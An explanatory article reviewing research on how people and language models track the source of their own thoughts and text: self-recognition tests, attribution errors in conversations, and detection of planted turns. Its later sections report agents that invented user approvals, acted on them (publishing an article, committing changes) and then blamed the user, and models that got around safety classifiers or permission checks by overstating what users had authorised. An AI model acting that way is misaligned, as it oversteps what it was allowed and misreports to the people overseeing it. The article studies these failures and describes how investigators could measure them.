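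Researchers disagree about whether people recognize their own thoughts the way they recognize their own movements. A movement produces sensations that the brain can compare with a prediction, but it isn't clear that a thought produces anything similar. Garrison and colleagues accept that patients have trouble monitoring their actions, but in 2017 they saw no direct evidence of a comparator for auditory processing. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* narrows the gap between movement and thought a little by extending prediction to movements that people only imagine. However, imagining a movement is still much closer to moving than worrying or remembering is.

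A threshold that is too low could also cause hallucinations. Scientific American describes a 2016 study in which healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words. Those more prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one. A failed comparator and a low threshold both predict false reports of a voice, so we can't tell which is responsible by counting errors. Testing people while they produce no inner speech could separate the two. A low threshold should still make them report voices in plain noise, whereas a failed comparator should not.

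### Borrowed ideas and swapped choices

People also make the reverse mistake of taking someone else's contribution for their own. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. In experiments by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989), people took turns naming members of a category, then tried to recall their own answers and to produce new ones. Other people's answers turned up in both lists, although participants had been told to leave them out.

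The two lists involve different failures. Someone who puts another person's answer on the list of their own answers has misjudged its source, while someone who offers it as new has not recognized it and so never considers who said it.

In choice blindness, people defend a decision they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the 15 rounds used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. In the other cases they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings.

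Participants explained the swapped choices about as specifically and confidently as their real ones. A comparator that checked each outcome against the intention should have caught most of the swaps, since the faces were often quite different. But the experimenter presented the swapped photograph as the one they had picked, which gave them a strong reason to accept it. An assistant tag on text that someone else wrote similarly gives a model false evidence that it wrote the text.

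### Tests for a system that reads its own output

Choice blindness experiments can be run on language model agents with little change. A researcher can replace an agent's recorded answer with the alternative it rejected, ask for its reasons, and see whether it objects or defends the replacement. The human experiments suggest making the change without warning and only once per subject. This is easier with models than with people, because a model with no stored memory can start each run with no record of earlier ones.

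The joystick condition suggests a test in which the agent causes text indirectly. Suppose the export agent writes a command that prints "the library tries three times". The sentence comes back under a tool tag, although the agent chose every word. An agent that tracks how the sentence came about should not count it as further evidence for its guess, but one that relies on the tag may treat it as independent confirmation.

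To test for the mixing that Dijkstra and Fleming found, researchers could let an agent form a guess, then show it a weak outside hint that either agrees or disagrees. Later they could ask the agent which source supplied the claim and how strong the outside evidence was. If the agent mixes its guess with the hint, it should overrate hints that agreed. Asking how confident it is would probably not be enough, because people's confidence doesn't reliably expose such errors, as Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming report in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (2024).

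The word-pair test needs its "new" option, which shows whether a system that has lost track of where words came from tends to attribute them to itself or to others. It also needs a real loss of information between study and test. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a version of this test to six models and note that in the simplest condition the model's own word was still in its context when it had to answer.

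The self-tickling experiment is harder to copy with a language model. Blakemore and colleagues could keep the touch the same and change who caused it, because a person's brain records the command separately from the sensation. A language model has only the tokens, which are the same whoever wrote them. Researchers can make a sentence fit the model's predictions less and less well, as the robots did to the touch by delaying and rotating it, and a model might respond to the mismatch between what it was about to write and what appeared. But an insertion that matched the model's own words exactly would produce no mismatch.

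Memory differs even more. People forget the wording and reconstruct the source from the details they still remember. A model's output comes back as exact text, often with a label, so in an intact context the model can read who is supposed to have said what. But it lacks most of the cues that people use. A sentence the model made up is as clear as one it read on a web page, and the only written record of mental effort is whatever reasoning the harness has kept. Compaction makes the model's memory more like a person's, because a summary preserves the gist and can drop the source. When the export agent reads "Library tries three times, 30 seconds per attempt" in its own summary, it is in much the same position as someone who remembers hearing that the pitcher broke.

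## Can a model recognise its own writing?

To test whether a language model can recognise its own writing, researchers show it a text in a fresh context, with no reliable label, and the model has to decide whether it wrote the text. Some models have scored above 90 per cent and others no better than guessing. This spread is partly due to the tests, because a model can pass some of them without recognising its writing and fail others even though it has the ability.

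### What guessing would score

In a pairwise test, the model sees two texts, one of them its own, and is asked to pick the one it wrote. Random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Many models favour whichever text comes first or last, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders.

In a yes-or-no test, the model gets one text and must answer whether it wrote it. The score a model can get without any skill depends on the mix of texts. If one text in ten is the model's own, a model that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time. In a naming test, the model picks the author from a list, and random guessing among ten candidates is right about 10 per cent of the time.

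Researchers can ask a model whether it wrote a text, then score either its yes-or-no answer or the probability it gave to "yes". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 10 per cent on its own texts and 2 per cent on everyone else's. It answers "no" every time, so its answers show no recognition. But its own texts always get the higher probability, so the probabilities separate them perfectly from the others.

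### Early results

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that also had human-written summaries. In pairwise tests, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5 per cent accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its own only from those written by people. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. Even then, its recognition showed only in the probabilities it gave to its answers, because it strongly tended to deny having written any summary, while the other two tended to claim every summary as their own.

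The researchers wanted to explain self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output above other text that people consider equally good. This matters because developers often use models to grade other models, and sometimes have a model grade its own output. After training on comparisons drawn from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90 per cent of the time. Across training runs, the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them.

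Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary with their own name on it. They showed no clear change on the other set, and Llama 2 showed none on either. At most, this shows that a model may favour a text when told that it wrote it. It doesn't show whether a model favours its own unlabelled text because it recognises the writing.

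Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested ten models in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They based their test on security questions, such as those asking for the name of a first pet. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it recognise itself. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique powers. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that gave away a model's name or maker. Finally, each model had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

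Some models scored above chance, but others scored well below it, which guessing can't explain. The weaker models tended to choose the stronger models' answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were choosing the best answer, whoever wrote it. They suggest this may come from training on human preferences, which rewards a model for producing the answers people rate highest and so may lead it to treat the best answer as its own.

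The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, used a harder task. A model continued a passage that a person had written, and later had to tell its continuation from the original. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) reports that several larger models succeeded but the small Llama 2 model did not. The Llama 2 model could therefore tell its writing from a person's in summaries but not in continuations.

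### From ten models in 2025 to the frontier in 2026

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognise their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then judged texts by all ten.

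On the yes-or-no test, the models averaged 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones, although the long texts should have contained more clues to their author. Always answering "no" would score 90 per cent, and answering "yes" to a random tenth of the texts would score 82 per cent. The lowest score on the long texts, 11.4 per cent, is about what a model would get by answering "yes" to nearly every text.

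On the naming test, accuracy was between 10 and 11 per cent for both text lengths, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94 per cent of their answers on the short texts and 97.7 per cent on the long ones, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 always recognised its own texts, but this is weak evidence of self-recognition because the models named GPT-4.1 disproportionately often whoever the author was.

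The models' written reasoning, where the researchers could read it, helps explain these results. Models often called GPT and Claude "top-tier" and credited them with good writing, much as the models in Davidson and colleagues' study had picked the best answer. GPT-5 sometimes decided that "gpt-5" must be a fake name because it knew of no such model. GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, said it was Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?". A model that doesn't know its own name is unlikely to pick it from a list, even if it recognises its own style. But the other nine models always named their own family correctly, so not knowing their identity can't explain all of the failure.

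A year later, models had become much better at the stylistic part of the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs and asked which model had written each one, without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each did so for about 98 per cent. The models cited habits such as Claude's spaces around dashes, Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and the way GPT models hedge their claims.

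To recognise its own writing, a model must identify more than the lab that produced it. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually choosing an older model from the same lab. For three models released before mid-2025, it named the exact model 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that models learn these styles from text that circulates under a model's name, and a new model has seen little text about itself. Models can also get the lab wrong. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output. A Claude model that claimed every text in Claude's style as its own would therefore claim Kimi K3's too.

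### The default assistant as the reference point

Post-training gives a model a default character, usually a helpful assistant, but a system prompt can make the same model write as a pirate or a librarian. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) uses such personas to examine what counts as "self" for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas. Then, in each persona and as the plain Assistant, it labelled every summary "Me" or "Someone else".

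As the Assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 on its own ordinary summaries. The probability was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. The same weights produced all of these summaries, so the answers should have been the same if they depended only on which model wrote the text. The Assistant also readily answered "Me" for summaries by the base model, which is Llama before post-training. Its answers seem to have depended on whether it could plausibly have written a text rather than whether it had.

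To predict these answers, G. compared the model's average entropy per token when it read a persona's text as the Assistant and when it read the same text as that persona:

ΔH = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(persona reading the text)

The Assistant claimed a text less often when it was much less certain than the text's persona about what came next. The correlation between this gap in certainty and how often the Assistant claimed the text was −0.81 across the 22 personas. The gap is large for a pirate's summary and small for a librarian's.

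The same rule failed when one persona judged another's text, such as a pirate judging a dragon's, with the author persona's entropy as the comparison. For the most distinctive personas, a better predictor was how much lower their entropy was than the Assistant's on the same text. When G. put each of the other personas in the Assistant's place, the Assistant remained among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. The model may in effect be comparing how well a text fits its current persona with how well it fits the default assistant. G. presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

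### Is low surprise the cue?

A model's own text tends to surprise it less than other text, so surprise is an obvious candidate for the cue that models use. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that it explains self-preference. They used conversations in which people had compared two models' answers, and measured how often a model agreed with those people when judging a pair that included its own answer:

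bias = P(agrees | people preferred the model's answer) − P(agrees | people preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 per cent of cases when they had preferred its answer, but in only 42.5 per cent when they had preferred the other one. The difference between these rates is its bias score, 0.52. Most of the other seven models scored much closer to zero, and three undervalued their own answers.

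Wataoka and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with how predictable each answer was to the model judging it. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not they had written it. On this account, a model favours its own text because that text is familiar to it. The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's probabilities, however, so this analysis leaves out the model with the strongest bias.

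Ackerman and Panickssery tested explicit claims of authorship instead of ratings, and found that how surprising a text was to the model predicted those claims poorly. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct texts from four collections, along with the article or passage and the instructions that the writer had received. In one collection, the model's own text was less surprising than the human text in 99 per cent of pairs, so always picking the less surprising text would have been almost perfectly accurate. But the correlation between surprise and the model's choices was −0.04 there, and it never exceeded 0.16 in any comparison. Famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence are also very predictable to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model that G. studied, yet it denies writing them.

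These findings are compatible, because a model could rate familiar text highly without attributing it to itself. Comparing how predictable the text is to this model and to other likely authors would give a better clue to authorship than low surprise alone. G. and Lindsey's finding that entropy is lowest when the default Assistant reads its own text may help reconcile the two accounts. The original prompt also matters. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that without it, detectors based on surprise don't consistently beat chance on text by Llama models.

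If Llama-3-8B-Instruct wasn't using surprise, it may have used what it learned about its own style in post-training. When it judged texts one at a time, it ranked its own above people's in 52 to 66 per cent of comparisons. Chance is 50 per cent, and the lowest of the four results could easily be luck. The base model performed at chance. The chat model had also learned that its texts were usually longer than people's. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, it could still tell its writing from people's, but had little or no ability to tell it from other chat models' writing.

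They then searched the model's activations for a "self" direction, a pattern that differs between the model's own texts and people's. Adding this pattern in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Adding it only while the model read a text also made the model more likely to claim that text. Removing the pattern cut claims of authorship from about 50 per cent to under 30 per cent. The pattern therefore helps produce the claims, but this doesn't make them accurate. The texts that matched it best were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it worst were unpleasant or technical. Much like the Assistant's in G.'s experiment, the model's claims seem to depend on whether a text sounds like something a trained assistant would write.

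### How a test can hide or imitate the ability

A model can recognise its own writing but be reluctant to claim it. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 reasoned that it should answer "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". That reasoning would lead to the same answer whether or not the model recognised the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Those exercises didn't test authorship, but the same reluctance could lower scores on tests that do. Bai and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers train commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

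Differences in answer quality can make a model seem better or worse at recognising its own writing than it is. If models always pick the best answer, the best model in a group will appear to recognise itself and the worst will appear unable to. Davidson and colleagues separately asked models which answer they preferred, which helps to expose this problem. Self-preference tests need a similar check because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, a model's preference for its own answers can reflect both bias and real differences in quality.

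It is harder to say whether recognising stock phrases counts as self-knowledge. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer 62 per cent of the time when the answers were plain, but 82 per cent of the time when its answer had a preamble. This was real knowledge of its own style if it knew that it tends to open that way, but not if it merely favoured preambles. The base version of Llama-3-8B shows how to tell the difference, because it also detected that the texts differed in length but wrongly guessed that the shorter ones were its own.

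The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Bai and colleagues asked for a yes or no, while Desai and colleagues had models list and quote the features they noticed before answering. In a related test of whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, listing the evidence first raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on AI-written texts with human ideas. But when Bai and colleagues told their models which ten candidates could have written the texts, the results barely changed.

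### Recognising a style without remembering the writing

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the continuation task from the Situational Awareness Dataset and describes it as recognising one's own traces "without contextual memory". The model's context contains no record of having written the text, so the model compares the text with what it has learned about how it writes rather than recalling it, as a person might do with the unsigned note.

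A model that identifies its own writing by style can fail to recognise text it wrote under another persona, or mistake text by a model with a similar style for its own. Even perfect knowledge of its own style would not always be enough. Suppose a model summarises the same article in two separate runs with the same prompt, then sees both summaries in a third run and has to say which came from the first. Both are equally typical of its writing, and it has no memory of either run, so it can only guess. To do better, it would need some record of the run in which it wrote the text.

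## Can a model keep track of who said what in a conversation?

Within a single conversation, a model usually has a record of who said what, because its earlier turns are still in context and role tags separate them from the user's. It lacks this record when it encounters its own writing in a fresh context. Small open models still often misattribute turns within a conversation, and users of deployed agents have reported cases in which an agent wrote an approval, acted on it and then insisted that the user had given it.

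### The word-pair test

Ranjan and colleagues adapted the word-pair test of human reality monitoring for six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. As in the human version, some pairs were complete and others had a blank for the second word. The model wrote out the second word in both cases, then had to say whether the user had supplied it ("external") or the model had made it up ("internal"). It also rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

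The researchers varied how much conversation separated the word from the question about its source. In the simplest arrangement, the model wrote the word and judged its source in one reply. In another, it judged the source two turns after writing the word. In the delayed test, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources, and then saw only the first word of each pair.

Without the delay, all six models correctly identified every word they had made up. This overstates how well some of them could tell the two sources apart, because they were too ready to answer "internal". When the steps came in separate turns, the smaller Gemma identified all of its own words but also labelled 52 per cent of the user's words as its own. Llama 3.3 made no mistakes of either kind in the same arrangement.

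Some mistakes began with copying, before the model had to judge the source. In the one-reply arrangement, the smaller Gemma wrote a different word from the user's in 63 per cent of cases, so it was arguably right if it then labelled that word as its own. Whenever it copied the word correctly, it also identified the source correctly. With separate turns, it copied much better but still labelled nearly half of the correctly copied words as its own.

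After the delay, the models did worse on their own words than on the user's. In half of the runs, the researchers also gave feedback after every answer, including the correct source.

| Delayed test | User's words identified | Model's own words identified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

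Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, so the models as a group did only slightly better than chance. Feedback removed the difference between the two kinds of word without raising the average.

To separate real discrimination from a habit of giving one answer, the researchers used a standard measure called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model calls its own words internal, F is how often it calls the user's words internal, and z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that says "internal" equally often for its own words and the user's scores zero, however often that is. Most models scored close to zero without feedback, so their 76 per cent accuracy on the user's words came largely from answering "external" most of the time. Llama 3.3 was the exception. In the runs with ten pairs, it scored 2.01 without feedback and 2.28 with it, where flawless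 answers would score about 2.8.

Feedback had the opposite effect on the smaller Gemma, whose score fell to −0.95 in the same runs, equivalent to getting about 30 per cent of answers right. A model with no information about the source can't be wrong that consistently. Repeating the answer given in the last feedback message wouldn't explain the score either. With five pairs of each kind in random order, that strategy would be right about 44 per cent of the time. The model seems to have had some information about the source but matched it to the wrong answer.

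After the delay, the models' confidence did not predict their accuracy. On the six-point scale, they were on average 0.001 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Without feedback they were 0.06 points more confident when right, and with feedback they were 0.06 points more confident when wrong. Even Llama 3.3, which became more accurate with feedback in the ten-pair runs, tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This was partly because its confidence differed between the user's words and its own. For the user's words alone, feedback made its confidence a better predictor of its accuracy.

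### What the models could still read

Every pair and every reply stayed in the conversation during the delayed test, so the models' errors need not come from forgetting, as people's usually do. The researchers replaced only the system message, which now explained the source question instead of the word task. A model could answer by finding the first word in an earlier user message and checking whether a word or a blank came after it.

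Some conversations may still have exceeded the maximum context length, which the researchers left at their software's default, and lost some of their text. This would most likely affect the longer runs with feedback, which added several sentences to every turn. But models also failed in the short runs without feedback. Doubling the number of pairs in those runs made almost no difference to accuracy, though it should have lowered accuracy if an overloaded memory were the main problem.

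The role tags were accurate, but they didn't show whether the model had copied a word or invented it. The model had to write out the second word in both cases, so copied and invented words appeared in assistant turns in the same format. Only the user message before each reply showed the difference. The export agent's summary had the same problem, since the model had written the 30 but taken it from the web page. The low scores therefore don't show that the models misread tags.

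The wording of the test may explain a good deal. The test showed the model the first word of a pair, which the user had always supplied, and asked about the second. A model that mistakenly answered about the first word would answer "external" every time. In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, one version of the larger Gemma labeled every one of its own words external. The models also had to answer in a fixed format that left no room to look up the pair before judging it.

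So the models that fail probably have trouble finding the right pair and understanding the question, rather than being misled by missing text or false labels. Ranjan and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could do so by having a model quote the user's message about the pair before it answers. If accuracy rose to near 100 per cent, the model had the information but had not used it. Llama 3.3's success shows that the task is possible as written. All six models are far behind those now used as agents, and the newest, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. A current model that can reason before answering would probably do much better on a test this short, although nobody seems to have published such a result.

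### Taking a user's idea for one's own

Evidence from more recent agents points to the reverse error. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to confident but wrong advice. One of their benchmarks used real software bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, which checks an agent's fix by running the project's own tests. A model that had seen the correct fix wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, always beginning with "I think". Adding this advice lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 77.2 to 68.8 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 78.0 to 70.8 per cent.

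The researchers noticed in the agents' reasoning that some had begun to describe the user's suggestion as their own. In one case, the user blamed how the software's login forms clean up usernames, and the agent later wrote that it had "initially" thought this was a data-cleaning problem in those forms. In another, the user proposed changing a function called "stack", and the agent wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself."

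To measure this, they used a language model as a judge. It first extracted every passage in which an agent said whose idea something was, then decided which of those passages concerned the planted suggestion. An agent may come up with the same wrong idea unaided, so the researchers also ran the judge on the same tasks without the suggestion. In both Gemini models, adding the suggestion more than doubled the rate at which the agent presented the idea as its own.

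The increase shows that the ideas came from the user, but it's weaker evidence that the agents were confused about their source. A person who accepts a colleague's suggestion may reasonably call it "my plan". The agents may also have echoed the "I think" that began every suggestion. "Initially, I thought" is harder to explain in these ways because it gives a false history of the idea, but Wu and colleagues never asked the agents who first proposed it. Asking that would distinguish adopting an idea from forgetting its source.

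Agents can also follow bad advice while crediting it correctly. One agent wrote that the bug description "correctly points out" the cause, but the description was wrong. The correct attribution didn't help because the agent never checked the claim. If an agent loses track of the source as well, it can't tell the user that their diagnosis was mistaken when the fix fails, because it treats the diagnosis as its own.

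### Another model's memory

In some experimental systems, agents exchange information without writing to each other. One model reads the key-value cache that another has built from its context. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested whether the receiving model can still tell its own information from the other model's.

Xu gave each of two copies of a model a private card for choosing a delivery service. In one example, the receiver's card listed reliability as the top priority, and its partner's card listed speed. Only the partner's card mentioned a six-dollar surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the receiver read its partner's cache alongside its own and asked which priority its own card had listed at the start.

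The receiver named the right surcharge every time, information that could only have come from its partner. But it gave the partner's priority as its own in 49.3 per cent of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. It never did this without the link. Across the 600 trials, each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to its partner, so a model that ignored ownership and picked the more compelling priority would be wrong about half the time. Rewriting the partner's card in the third person, to make clear whose priority it was, hardly helped.

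A text message worked much better. The partner wrote and signed a short reflection on its decision, which Xu placed after the receiver's card. With this message, neither model claimed the partner's priority as its own. When Xu removed the signature, Qwen claimed it in 14.6 per cent of answers and Llama still never did.

Cache position may explain part of the difference. Cache entries record each token's position but not which model it belonged to, and the link gave both caches the same positions. When Xu moved the partner's cache in front of the receiver's without changing its content, Qwen's false claims fell to 5.0 per cent, but Llama's fell only to 43.4 per cent.

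Even Qwen had not learned which priority belonged to whom. When asked for its partner's priority, it answered correctly in 12.8 per cent of cases after the move, down from 17.3 per cent before. The partner's priority had become less prominent in all its answers, whoever they were about. Qwen's answers about the link also barely distinguished its partner's memory from its own. With the partner's cache at double strength, it said in 96.1 per cent of answers that someone had inserted another participant's memory, and it said the same in 93.9 per cent when the inserted memory was a copy of its own.

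Xu tested two small models on one artificial task. Besides differing from the cache in form, the message contained only a short reflection instead of the whole card and came later in the text, so the result doesn't show which property of text protects the receiver. The protection was also partial. After reading an unsigned message, both models said in more than 40 per cent of answers that they were now using the partner's priority, even though they mostly remembered their original one.

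### Approvals that the user never gave

The best-known reports of an agent confusing itself with its user come from Gareth Dwyer, a programmer who uses Claude Code. Dwyer (2026) recounts in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* that he asked it to preview an article and list the five worst typos or errors. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article uncorrected. When he asked whether it had really done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and republished the article. Dwyer had switched off the permission checks that would normally interrupt such an action.

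In Dwyer's second example, Claude failed to find some of the flights he wanted and asked whether to try again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, saying "That's enough, thanks!", praising one of the fares and promising to check the missing routes by hand.

Others have reported similar cases. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a Reddit user whose agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another case, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as permission to save the changes. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026), from an independent website about Claude Code's faults, lists a bug report in which the model invented tool output "and even a user instruction" when part of a batch of tool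 calls was cancelled or the batch seemed to have returned nothing.

### Three explanations and the log that could decide

The harness may have put the model's words into a user message. Dwyer at first thought so, because it would explain why Claude was so sure that he had written them. If so, Claude correctly read a wrong label. Other harness faults have affected Claude Code. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Anthropic traced two months of complaints to three problems in the harness, not the models. One of them kept deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. That fault removed text rather than relabeling it, so it shows only that a harness can damage a conversation without anyone noticing at first.

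A labelling fault can't be the full explanation, because ordinary software doesn't compose sentences like "leave them as is". A model must have written them, possibly a second model working for the first, or a feature that drafts suggested replies for the user, if the harness sent a draft by mistake.

Another possibility is that Claude wrote the user's side of the conversation itself. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every speaker in a dialogue, and the most likely text after "is this enough to work with?" is an answer. Normally the model produces a marker that ends its turn, and the harness waits for the user. If the model doesn't produce the marker, it may go on to write the reply it expects. This would explain the thanks and the small talk in the flight example. Some users who left Claude Code to monitor long-running jobs have described invented messages that began with "Human:",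 which also suggests that the model was writing for both speakers.

Finally, the approval may have been correctly labeled as part of an assistant turn, and Claude may have attributed it to the user because it sounded like something a user would write. Ye and colleagues call this kind of mistake role confusion. It would explain Claude's reply to Dwyer but not where the approval came from. The last two explanations fit together well, since Claude could have written the approval in the user's voice and later mistaken it for the user's. They explain the question about saving changes less well, because "Shall I commit this progress?" doesn't sound like an approval from anyone.

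Dwyer writes in his later article that readers told him about similar behaviour in other companies' products, including ChatGPT's website, which makes a fault specific to Claude Code less likely as a general explanation. Readers also noticed that the problem tends to appear when the context is nearly full. This is consistent with a fault in either the model or the harness, because models may follow long contexts less reliably, and a harness is most likely to start cutting or summarising at that point.

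Screenshots can't establish who wrote "Please deploy", because they show how the harness displayed the text, not how it labelled the text for the model. To find where the phrase first appeared, investigators would need the exact input and raw output of every model call, including the role markers and any calls to helper models. If a model produced the phrase and the next request included it in a user message, the harness mislabelled it. If the phrase appeared in Claude's output and stayed in an assistant turn, Claude wrote the user's reply and misread the conversation when it later denied doing so. If the phrase appeared in the record of what Dwyer typed or clicked, he sent it himself, perhaps without noticing.

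Investigators could use the same log to replay the conversation many times, putting the sentence sometimes in a user message and sometimes in an assistant turn, and ask Claude who wrote it. If its answer changed to match the role label, the original label was probably wrong. If it named the user either way, it was going by the wording.

### How often it happens

Anthropic has not clearly confirmed the problem. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to "hallucinate inputs". That could mean invented user messages, but also invented files or tool results. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use also found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with cases in which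 the model launched helper agents without permission checks, these made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. That figure isn't a rate for invented approvals, because overstating a real permission is different from inventing one.

The users' reports are even weaker evidence of frequency. They show that agents sometimes act on approvals that their users say they never gave, but nobody knows how many conversations passed without such an incident. Dwyer saw this happen several times in one day and then not again for months, and he points out that people may notice only when an agent gives itself permission to do something harmful. A fault that occurred once in a million turns would still produce 100 cases a day on a service that handled 100 million turns daily. The apparent link with long conversations is also hard to interpret, because a conversation with more turns has more chances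 to go wrong.

A developer could measure the rate directly. Whenever an agent states that the user has approved something, software can check whether the stored conversation contains a user message giving that approval. This would catch approvals that appear only in assistant turns. To catch approvals that the harness had mislabelled as user messages, the software would also have to compare each user message with a separate record of what the user sent.

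## Does a model notice when its earlier turns have been forged or edited?

Some models can detect that they didn't write part of their side of a conversation, but usually only when asked. They seem to rely mainly on differences from their own style, so an edit that changes a fact but not the style is much harder to detect.

### Planting an opinion

If a researcher plants a turn in which a model says it wants to take over the world, and the model then disavows it, this shows little about whether the model recognised the turn as foreign. Safety training would produce the same reaction. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee. They started with 1,527 questions, each worded seven ways, and kept a question for a given model only if that model gave the same answer to all seven. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5, and eight models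 had enough to be included.

If a model always chose indie games over blockbusters, the researchers planted an argument for blockbusters in one of three places:

- **Reasoning.** They began a train of thought that leaned towards blockbusters and stopped it mid-sentence, so that the model had to carry on from there. Claude doesn't let outsiders write in its hidden reasoning, so they put the planted thoughts in its visible answer, after a tag that marked them as thinking.
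- **The start of the answer.** They supplied roughly the first 25 words, again stopping mid-sentence.
- **A past turn.** They invented a complete earlier reply in favour of blockbusters, then had the user ask for one final answer.

For the main results, the model under test had written the planted text itself, in a separate run where it was told which side to argue. This made the test harder than detecting text written by someone else.

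The researchers measured detection and resistance. A model detected planted text if, when asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been planted, it answered "not me" rather than "me". It had to answer without reasoning first. A model resisted if its reply moved away from the planted opinion, usually back to its own, regardless of what it said about authorship.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 caught

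Opus 4.5 missed most of the planted text that opposed its preference. It detected 34 per cent of the planted reasoning, 35 per cent of the planted openings and 9 per cent of the planted past turns. It never labelled its own unaltered text as someone else's, so in this test it was reliable when it did label text that way.

A model could catch every planted text by always answering "not me", so the researchers also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of planted texts it catches and the share of genuine texts it accepts. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Opus scored between 55 and 68 per cent, depending on where the text appeared.

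Some of the misses were due to how the model was questioned. With the most effective prompting, Opus detected 95 per cent of the planted reasoning. For past turns, its balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70 per cent when it could reason before answering or when the prompt explained how prefills work. A plainer question, which asked only whether it had written every word of its previous turns, produced lower scores than the standard question in all three places.

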